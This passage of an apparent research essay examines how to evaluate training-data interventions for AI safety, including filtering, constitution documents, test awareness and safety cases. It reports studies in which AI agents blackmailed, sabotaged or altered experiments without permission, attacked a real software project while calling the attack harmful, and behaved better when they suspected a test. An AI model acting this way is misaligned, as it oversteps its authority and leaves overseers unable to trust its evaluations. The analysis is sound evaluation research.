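Models can also learn principles from documents. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning.

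These results seem to conflict with those of the other two studies, since Tice and colleagues had little success with fiction and OpenAI found little transfer to agents. Larger models may be better at drawing general lessons from stories. Anthropic's stories also described how the AI reached its decisions, which may teach more than stories that only include a well-behaved AI. The reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only success at reasoning and coding. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

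Even after the more successful training, a model can fail in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original agentic scenarios, but they warn that it might cause harm in situations they hadn't tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues then searched for such situations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). In one, an AI agent at a fictional lab is asked to run an experiment it has objected to. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it always told the team what it had done.

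With only 20 runs, the 95% interval for this rate is about 22% to 61%. The researchers also looked for scenarios that produce failures, and refined this one using Opus 4.5 itself. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would do this in normal use, but the old score of 0% gave no indication of this behavior.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

A standard set of questions can also miss bad behaviour because the questions lack the cues that trigger it. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy was to mix good examples in with the bad ones.

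Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on two OpenAI models in *Conditional misalignment*. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions, then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix.

They then asked the same questions with a harmless instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the coding examples. With 20% insecure code in the mix, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were now bad.

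How much this matters depends on how often the cue appears. Suppose a model gives bad answers 22.3% of the time with the cue and 0.4% without it. If 1% of requests contain the cue, the overall rate is about 0.6%. If half contain it, as might happen with a coding assistant, the rate is about 11%. The standard questions would give the same reassuring score in both cases.

The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, making every fish recipe harmful and all the others normal. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the model gave no bad answers to general questions. But when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were bad. On a standard test of truthfulness, the model did as well as before the training.

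Further training on good examples reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A GPT-4o model trained first only on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful conversations, still gave bad answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without the cue.

These experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show that filtered pretraining data would have the same effect, but they do suggest a problem for imperfect filters. If a filter removes most of the bad examples, the rest are heavily diluted by harmless text, and a model might learn to behave badly only in the contexts where those examples occur. Developers could check for this by adding features of the removed text to their test questions. However, they can do that only for bad data they know about, and they know least about the examples the filter missed.

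Adding good documents doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment either. Tice and colleagues tested whether their documents protected a model against it and got negative results.

### What models answer and what they do

The clearest comparison of a model's answers and actions followed an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real, unrelated software project during a hacking test by AISI. The attack failed, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

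Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation without internet access. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs, the model then continued the task. In others, they asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful or outside the rules.

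The added evidence changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, it stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. Only a section that explicitly told it not to attack made a large difference, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three of the models.

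Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. One possible reason is that a questionnaire raises the ethical question explicitly, while an agent in the middle of a task has to notice it unprompted. They also found that the models' written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

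This comparison doesn't exactly match a misalignment questionnaire, because AISI asked the models to judge an action, while Tice and colleagues asked theirs to choose one. A model might judge an action harmful and still correctly predict that it would take it. AISI also ran the models without the safeguards that normally block hacking, so the attack rates don't apply to ordinary use. But if a model can recognise harm and cause it anyway, testing whether it recognises harm isn't enough to show how it will behave.

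The mismatch also appears outside hacking. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a "knowing–doing gap" between models' moral judgments and their behaviour as agents. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b trained to follow written principles. None gave extremely bad answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment, but in an agentic test two of them sent confidential documents to an outside address, which the original model refused to do. These are single examples, so they show that such a failure can happen but not how often.

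The same study also shows how much the results depend on what testers count as a bad answer. The trained versions gave mildly bad answers to between 15% and 40.5% of the standard questions, compared with 1% for the original model. Counting only extreme answers would have missed this difference.

Some evidence supports asking models questions. Kutasov and colleagues trained a series of models on different amounts and mixtures of documents about Claude's constitution. Models whose answers to open questions about values fitted the constitution better also tended to do better on the blackmail test. Buyse and colleagues proposed a similar check for medicine, in which researchers look across many trials to see whether a larger effect on the surrogate goes with a larger effect on the outcome.

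The correlation is encouraging, but it covers one family of models and one type of intervention. The larger datasets probably improved both scores, and the blackmail test is a fictional scenario. A questionnaire might help developers choose between versions of that kind of training, but still mislead them if they compare that training with a filter or train on documents written to match the questions.

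### How awareness of a test can change the score

A model may behave well because it recognises that someone is testing it. If an intervention makes the model better at recognising tests, the score can improve with no change in how the model behaves in real use. A simple equation shows how:

score = a × t + (1 − a) × u

Here, a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, t is the rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and u is the rate in the other runs. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 10% of the tests, its score is 18.2%. If new training data raises the share it recognises to 80% without changing either rate, the score falls to 5.6%. In real use, assuming the model doesn't mistake it for a test, the model misbehaves 20% of the time both before and after the new training.

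Data interventions could plausibly have this effect because documents about AI safety often describe how researchers test models. OpenAI warns that its added documents might make a model more aware of tests instead of better behaved. Filtering out AI-related text might make a model less able to recognise a test. A model trained on the added documents could then score better than one trained on filtered data only because it is better at recognising the test. This is less of a concern for the small models that Tice and colleagues trained, which were probably too weak to reason much about who was testing them.

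In AISI's study, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that didn't continue the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement over earlier Claude models may come from test awareness, because Opus 5.5 mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating its alignment. A developer who looked only at attack rates would have credited all of the improvement to better training.

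Models that suspect they are being tested can also behave worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, usually on weak grounds, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. A model may see no reason to hold back if it believes its actions have no real effects. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay experiment because the model so often suspected a simulation. But in separate simulations, AISI found that it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. How suspicion affects a score may depend on whether the model thinks the test measures its ethics or its hacking skills.

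Bad behaviour in a simulation still counts as evidence, because a model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the results are often hard to interpret. In the scenario about the fictional lab, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues found that it mentioned a possible test in 12 of the 20. Secret sabotage was about as common in those runs (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8), but the samples are too small to show whether suspicion made a difference. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

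More realistic tests would reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes agentic tests that none of the models could reliably tell apart from records of real use, although it lists test awareness among its limitations. To evaluate a data intervention, researchers could give such tests to matched models and compare how often each one misbehaves and how often it suspects a test. If the model with added documents misbehaved less often than the others and suspected a test no more often, its lower score would be much stronger evidence of a change in behaviour.

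## Which evidence is adequate for which decision

No developer can measure everything that determines whether a data intervention lowers catastrophic risk, and most decisions don't require it. Salaudeen and colleagues' rule that bolder claims need stronger evidence also applies to decisions. A developer may want to add a data intervention as an extra safeguard, choose between several, or rely on one to justify releasing a model or dropping another safeguard.

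Removing another safeguard because a filter is in place can require much more confidence in the filter than adding it did. Suppose a filter costs $1 million to add and would prevent $100 million in expected harm if it works. It is worth adding if there is more than a 1% chance that it works. Now suppose the filter is in place, and the developer is considering switching off a monitoring system that costs $5 million to run. The monitor is redundant if the filter works, but otherwise it prevents the same $100 million in harm. Switching it off makes sense only if the developer is more than 95% sure that the filter works.

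| Decision | What the developer must show | Evidence that is usually enough |
|---|---|---|
| Add an extra layer | It probably helps and does little damage | A matched comparison on a cheap test, and a check of the abilities that should survive |
| Choose between interventions | One works better than the others for its cost | Several test formats, repeated training runs, recovery costs, and a retest of the winner |
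| Release a model or drop a safeguard because of it | The remaining risk is acceptable, even if people attack or retrain the model | All of the above, plus tests with tools and source texts, a threshold fixed in advance and, for misuse, a human trial or a cheap test calibrated against one |

### Does a cheap measure need only cheap evidence?

The argument for a low standard of evidence is strongest when other safeguards can fail. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers Anthropic uses to catch bioweapons requests were off for 11 months of exchanges with its contractors. If filtering the training data had kept the model from learning the material, the model would have been less useful to a malicious contractor even while the classifiers were off.

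Besides costing money, data interventions can have side effects. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on stories about good AIs, for example, scored up to 11 points lower on reasoning. Filters can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the guardrails on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company used open-weight models instead. That might not have worked if filtering had removed hacking knowledge from every open model.

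False reassurance could do even more harm. Suppose expected harm is 60 units a year with a monitoring system and 100 without it, and a filter lowers either figure by 10%. If the developer keeps the monitor, expected harm falls from 60 to 54. If the developer drops the monitor because of a good test score, it rises to 90. The filter therefore increases harm on average if the chance that it leads the developer to drop the monitor is greater than one in six.

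Filtering training data may also take time away from more effective work. Applying an existing keyword list takes little time, but building a custom filter could occupy a biosecurity team for months. The team might otherwise work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends and which could stop attackers regardless of which model they use.

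Evidence that is easy to collect is therefore enough to justify an inexpensive measure, provided the developer checks for side effects and does not treat the measure as a reason to relax other safeguards. The second condition is harder to meet, because a company that has announced a safer model will be tempted to relax them.

### Choosing between interventions

A developer choosing between filters only needs to know which one lowers the risk of catastrophe most, not by how much. A mistake usually means choosing the second-best filter, so the standard of evidence can be moderate. But a single test can easily rank the options wrongly. Filtering did better than circuit breaking on cloze questions but worse on multiple choice, and in the 4chan experiment, the model trained on the cleanest dataset was the more toxic one after treatment.

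Choosing the filter with the best score also exaggerates how well it works. If twenty filters work equally well and chance moves each score by about one point, the best-scoring one will seem about 1.9 points better than it is, on average. A developer can correct for this by retesting the chosen filter on new questions. The comparison should also include how much effort it takes to restore the capabilities each filter removed.

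### Relying on an intervention

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing model weights openly. For that decision, the size of the drop in benchmark scores matters much less than how dangerous the released model is. A filter could halve a model's usefulness to attackers and still leave it more useful than anything else they can get.

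SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that wrongly ruling out a biological danger is far worse than wrongly suspecting one. When the evidence that a filter works is ambiguous, a developer should therefore assume that the filter has failed.

Owners of closed models can accept somewhat weaker evidence, because they can still tighten safeguards after release. According to the post on METR's site, a few months of higher risk may then be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

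### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

SecureBio ranks four kinds of evidence on whether AI increases biological risk. Theoretical arguments are the weakest. Tests of models, which range from multiple-choice questions to simulated research projects, are stronger. Trials that measure what people achieve in a real laboratory are stronger still. Actual attacks or near-misses would be the strongest, though investigators might struggle to show that the attacker would have failed without AI.

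The post compares tests to cell experiments in drug development, which are more informative than theory and much cheaper than patient trials. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, compared with millions for a large trial, and testers can run it again on every new model. A low score can also help rule out a danger.

SecureBio develops such tests, so it has an interest in defending them, but it openly acknowledges their faults in the post. The link between test results and potential harm is poorly understood, companies have an incentive to lower a score that triggers regulation, and answers can leak into training data. Trials can also mislead. A trial with too few participants or the wrong tasks may show no risk only because it couldn't have detected any.

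The ranking needs some adjustment for data interventions because it concerns whether models are dangerous, not whether a filter makes them less so. Even a well-run trial that compares access to an ordinary model with access to the internet gives no direct information about a filter. A cheap test of matched models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, is better evidence of the filter's effect.

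Incidents are also better evidence that a danger exists than that a filter reduces it. Suppose a certain kind of attack happens once every ten years on average, and a filter halves that rate. The chance of a year without an attack is then about 95% with the filter and 90% without it, so a year without an attack after a filtered release is almost no evidence that the filter worked.

### Correlates of uplift

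SecureBio's most useful proposal is to find "correlates of uplift", which are results from cheap tests that predict how much a model would help people in a laboratory. Measuring that help directly requires expensive trials. Vaccine researchers similarly use "correlates of protection", such as antibody levels, to estimate how well a vaccine protects people without waiting for them to fall ill.

Researchers would first run a large trial and record how participants used the models. They would identify where a model helped someone past a difficulty or failed to, and match those points to benchmark tasks on the same methods. If the difference between two models' scores on those tasks matches the difference in what participants achieved with them, the benchmark could replace the next trial at perhaps a tenth of the cost.

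A calibration based on ordinary models may not hold for filtered ones. Vaccines have a similar problem, since an antibody level that predicts protection for one vaccine can mislead for another that works through a different part of the immune system. A simple equation shows what researchers would have to check:

success rate = a + b × score + c × filtered

Here, "filtered" is 1 for a filtered model and 0 for any other. The calibration works for filtered models only if c is close to zero, which is again Prentice's requirement that two models with the same score must help people equally.

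For example, suppose that in trials with three unfiltered models, people succeed 8%, 12% and 16% of the time with models that score 30%, 50% and 70%. A filter lowers the strongest model's score from 70% to 40%. The line through the three results predicts that people using the filtered model will succeed 10% of the time, a fall of six points. If they actually succeed 15% of the time in a trial, c is five points and the filter's real benefit is only one point.

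Researchers therefore need to calibrate the test with models filtered in more than one way, because a keyword list and a token filter could leave models with different abilities. Participants should also have a search engine and the relevant papers, or the calibration will apply only to people who rely on the model's memory. Researchers shouldn't extrapolate beyond the range of scores they tested. SecureBio warns that usefulness can jump once a model passes some threshold, as it did when coding agents became good enough for real work.

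No such calibration exists yet for filtered models. Maiwald and colleagues say nobody has benchmarks that translate scores on protein tasks into biological risk. But a first attempt may not need a new trial, because according to the METR post, researchers can easily add another model to a planned one, although each extra group still needs enough people. Trials at a computer, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran, could be a cheaper intermediate check.

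Researchers could also take the questions that participants asked in an earlier trial, give them to matched filtered and unfiltered models, and have specialists mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the filtered model did just as well on the questions whose answers had helped participants progress, the filter probably wouldn't have held those participants back. However, this method misses the better follow-up questions that people might ask after getting a worse answer.

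### A sound study of misuse

A study that a developer could rely on would need most of the following steps:

1. Train matched models with and without the filter, several times each. Otherwise, researchers may credit the filter with a difference that came from chance or from some other change in training.
2. Ask people who haven't seen the filter or its source documents to write the test, and keep the questions private. This guards against a filter that mainly deletes the answers. It also guards against leaks, a problem for the 186 of 210 safety benchmarks that, by Yu and colleagues' count, use fixed data.
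3. Include open questions and long tasks as well as multiple choice. This guards against mistaking a loss of exam skill for a loss of usefulness. In the same review, 143 benchmarks used only isolated, single exchanges.
4. Give all the models the same search tool and library of papers. This guards against the assumption that a model can't help with what it doesn't remember.
5. Retrain the filtered models with several budgets, such as $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and report how much ability returns at each. This guards against treating a cheaply reversible change as permanent. The budgets should include the cost of finding good data.
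6. Use an equivalence test to show that the abilities meant to survive did survive. This guards against overlooking damage, and against presenting a generally weaker model as a safer one.
7. Fix the threshold for success before seeing any results. This guards against choosing whichever standard the filter happens to meet.
8. If a release depends on the filter, run a human trial or use a test that trials have calibrated. This guards against assuming that a weaker model makes people less successful.

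The threshold should describe what an attacker can do, since a percentage on a test is hard to interpret. For example, a developer could require that the filtered model, after $10,000 of retraining and with access to search, complete no more of the tasks than the best open model already available. An attacker may find a better method than the testers did, so a benchmark's failure rate is best treated as a lower bound on the risk in real use. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend adding a safety margin, as engineers do.

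The protein-model study by Maiwald and colleagues comes close to this design. It uses matched models and an equivalence test, and it reports the resources needed for recovery. It also shows how difficult it is to meet the full list, since the researchers could manage only one training run per model.

### How many training runs

Two models trained on the same text will usually get slightly different scores, because training starts from random values and takes the data in random order. Most published error bars leave out this variation.

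Suppose benchmark scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of three points. If researchers train one filtered and one unfiltered model, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about eight points, so a seven-point drop might be due to chance. With five models of each kind, the margin falls to about four points. Researchers who train only one of each also can't estimate the variation between runs from their own data, so they can't tell whether a drop is larger than chance would explain.

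A company won't train its largest model ten times to test a filter, but it could repeat the runs with small models of several sizes, measure how much the scores vary, and check the result once on a large model. Repeating only the last stage of training would take even less compute, but would probably understate the variation. This much care isn't necessary for very large effects, such as the fall from 45% to 9% on the misalignment questionnaire.

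### Showing that an ability survived

Developers often report no significant loss of general ability, but this may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. Suppose two models each answer about 70% of 500 questions correctly, and the one trained on filtered data scores one point lower. The 90% interval for the true difference runs from a gain of about four points to a loss of about six, so the developer has found no significant loss but can't rule out a serious one.

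An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the ability survived. Researchers choose the largest loss they would accept, say three points, and make that claim only if the whole interval lies within three points of zero. The filter in this example fails with 500 questions, but it passes with 10,000 questions and the same one-point drop, because the interval then extends only to a loss of about two points.

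Maiwald and colleagues set their margin at 0.02 nats, a unit of prediction error. A rise of that size means the model gives the right answer a probability about 2% lower on average. Filtering changed the error on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats, well within the margin. On viral proteins, the widest filter raised the error of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.161 nats, or a probability about 15% lower. These results are good evidence that the filter was selective.

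The test protects only the abilities that researchers include, so specialists in neighbouring fields should help choose the questions.

### A sound study of misalignment

Misalignment studies need a different design because the intervention usually adds examples of good behaviour, and a model may learn to behave well only in situations similar to those examples.

| Step | Error it guards against |
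|---|---|
| Train matched models several times, and put each through full post-training | Crediting the documents with a difference that is due to chance or that later training removes |
| Include models trained on neutral text about AI safety | Crediting the good examples when exposure to the subject made the difference |
| Test situations far from the added documents, written by people who haven't read them | Mistaking a narrow lesson for a general change |
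| Use long tasks with tools, and include cues that might trigger bad behaviour | Mistaking good answers for good conduct |
| Measure how often each model suspects a test | Crediting better values when the model has only become better at spotting tests |
| Fine-tune the models on ordinary business data and test again | Assuming that the improvement survives customisation |
| Run an equivalence test on ordinary work, including requests that only sound dangerous | Mistaking excessive caution or incompetence for good values |
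| Fix the acceptable rate of serious misbehaviour and the number of test runs in advance | Stopping as soon as the results look good |

Researchers rarely include the neutral text, but it could change the conclusion. In OpenAI's experiment, bad examples also seemed to help on the chat tests, so researchers who tested only good examples would have attributed the whole improvement to the good examples.

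The acceptable rate of misbehavior also has to be very low for agents that do millions of tasks. If a model never misbehaves in n independent test runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. No misbehavior in 300 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 1%, or 10,000 incidents in a million tasks. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without misbehavior, and the result would apply only to the kinds of situation in the test.

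### What could replace a laboratory trial

In a misuse trial, researchers can observe whether people succeed at harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. There is no close equivalent for misalignment, because the model itself is the subject, it may detect that it is being tested, and nobody knows which harmless situation would show how it behaves when it could gain real power. Developers therefore have to combine weaker methods.

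Realistic agent tasks are the closest substitute for observing models in real work. Testers can copy the files, tools and interruptions of that work, and check whether models can distinguish the simulation from the real thing. They can run thousands of such tasks on matched models, which would be impossible with people. But a simulation may leave out the opportunity that would lead a model to misbehave, and a more capable model may detect flaws that its predecessor missed.

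Outside audits reduce a different problem, the developer's interest in a good result. An auditor could receive several matched models without knowing which one had the intervention, then look for bad behaviour by any method. If the auditor found as much bad behaviour in the treated model as in the others, the developer's own tests had probably missed something. Audit results can depend heavily on the set-up, however. Anzen Research audited Kimi K3 in two configurations that differed in host, use of reasoning and request filtering. Misalignment results differed several-fold between them, and the model almost always identified the situation as a test.

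Monitoring models in real use avoids much of the artificiality of tests. CBS News reports that when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. A company could similarly monitor its agents for unauthorised actions. It could also give two matched models to different users and compare how often each misbehaves.

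Such a comparison takes a lot of data. If an ordinary model does something seriously wrong in 10 of every million tasks and the intervention halves that, a company would need about 4.7 million tasks with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large developer can easily collect that many, but a small one can't. The monitor must also catch the same share of each model's serious wrongdoing, since an intervention that taught a model to hide its actions would otherwise look like a success. A company should use this method only after it has reason to think both versions are safe enough to release.

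Anyone who uses a misalignment intervention to justify an open release can't count on monitoring and has to rely on simulations and audits. This is a good reason to demand a larger margin of safety.

### Citing a data intervention in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer gives a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It criticises AI developers for arguing mainly that tests of a finished model found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and a successful test flight is only part of the argument that they are safe.

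On this view, data interventions fit naturally into a safety case as an early step a developer takes to reduce a hazard. Feakins and colleagues include a worked example of a safety case whose main claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model only appearing to share its developers' goals) and weapons-related abilities. For each, it lists controls during development, at release and afterwards. Anthropic's filtering study is part of the evidence.

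The accompanying risk analysis attributes weapons knowledge to the pretraining data and sensibly assumes that developers can't remove it completely because there is too much text. It therefore adds post-training to make the model refuse harmful requests, and leaves a named person or organisation to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

Still, Anthropic's study is weak evidence about any other system. It shows that one filter lowered the score of a model that had very little knowledge to begin with. A developer can cite it to show that filtering can work, but still needs to measure its own model. Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms what a company has already decided. A developer could easily use a published study and a lower score in this way.

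We can test how much an argument depends on a data intervention by asking whether its conclusion would hold without it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions in one sentence that OpenAI filtered some weapons-related data, then immediately acknowledges that malicious users can fine-tune open models. Its case for release rests on how dangerous the model became after OpenAI's own hostile fine-tuning, and on what other open models could already do. Those results would stand even if the filter had done nothing, so OpenAI didn't need strong evidence that the filter worked.

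Moonshot's argument for Kimi K3.1 Pro depends much more on its data cuts. Without them, the model would have outscored its open DeepSeek rival on the hacking test and failed the standard of not extending the frontier, which The Indian Express quoted. Moonshot therefore needs to show how hard it would be to restore the missing 9.5 points, as well as report the score, because an attacker who could restore them easily would have a model above the frontier.

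Many developers have published less than Moonshot. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the model providers that reported safety filtering described their methods, how much data they removed or the precise effect on the model. Outsiders can't assess a safety case that cites such a filter.

A useful entry would state a claim that someone could prove wrong, such as "With $10,000 of retraining, public papers and a search tool, our testers could not get the model to complete more tasks than existing open models." It would also list the attacks they tried, state the assumption that nobody has a much better one, name who accepted the remaining risk, and describe what would change the conclusion. If someone finds a new attack on a closed model, the developer might tighten its safeguards. With an open model, the developer can only apply the lesson to the next release, so the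 original argument has to hold even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Would these standards stall useful work?

Critics could object that only the richest companies could meet such demands, and that the demands would delay safeguards that probably help. SecureBio similarly argues that people who dismiss tests are asking for evidence that the field lacks the resources to produce as fast as companies release new models. Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, because new models keep coming out in the meantime.

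The objection holds for adding an extra layer. A developer with a plausible filter, a small matched comparison and no sign of serious side effects should use the filter now and study it later. Shared filters, which the Singapore Consensus recommends, would reduce the effort further, since one good study could serve every developer who uses the same filter on similar data.

Many of the better measurements are also inexpensive. The figures below come from Maiwald and colleagues, Tice and colleagues, SecureBio and the METR post:

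| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One retraining attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, with data already available | Under $100 |
| One more training run of a model that size | $35,000 |
| A new biology benchmark | Tens of thousands of dollars to $2.9 million |
| A large laboratory trial with beginners | $1.9 million |

Training five filtered and five unfiltered models of that size would cost about $350,000. If a developer spent another $200,000 on an independent test, it could complete most of the misuse study for less than a third of the price of a laboratory trial. However, the benchmark would need replacing, because models beat most benchmarks within months, according to the METR post. That brings the yearly cost of benchmarks closer to that of a trial.

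Small developers often won't need this evidence. If an unfiltered model does badly on hard tasks even with search and retraining, its developer can argue that the model is too weak to add much danger, and so that the filter doesn't matter. But a company that can train a model as large as Moonshot's, with about three trillion parameters, can afford to spend a few million dollars on evidence.

The standards would burden a mid-sized company that wants to publish the weights of a powerful model and argue that filtering makes it safe, since it may not be able to pay for a trial or wait for the results. Delaying the release also has a downside, because open models help defenders and researchers who can't use closed ones. The METR post suggests that AI companies could pool their money for trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Until results are available, the company could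 offer the model through its own servers, where it can monitor use and tighten the safeguards, and publish the weights later if the evidence supports it.
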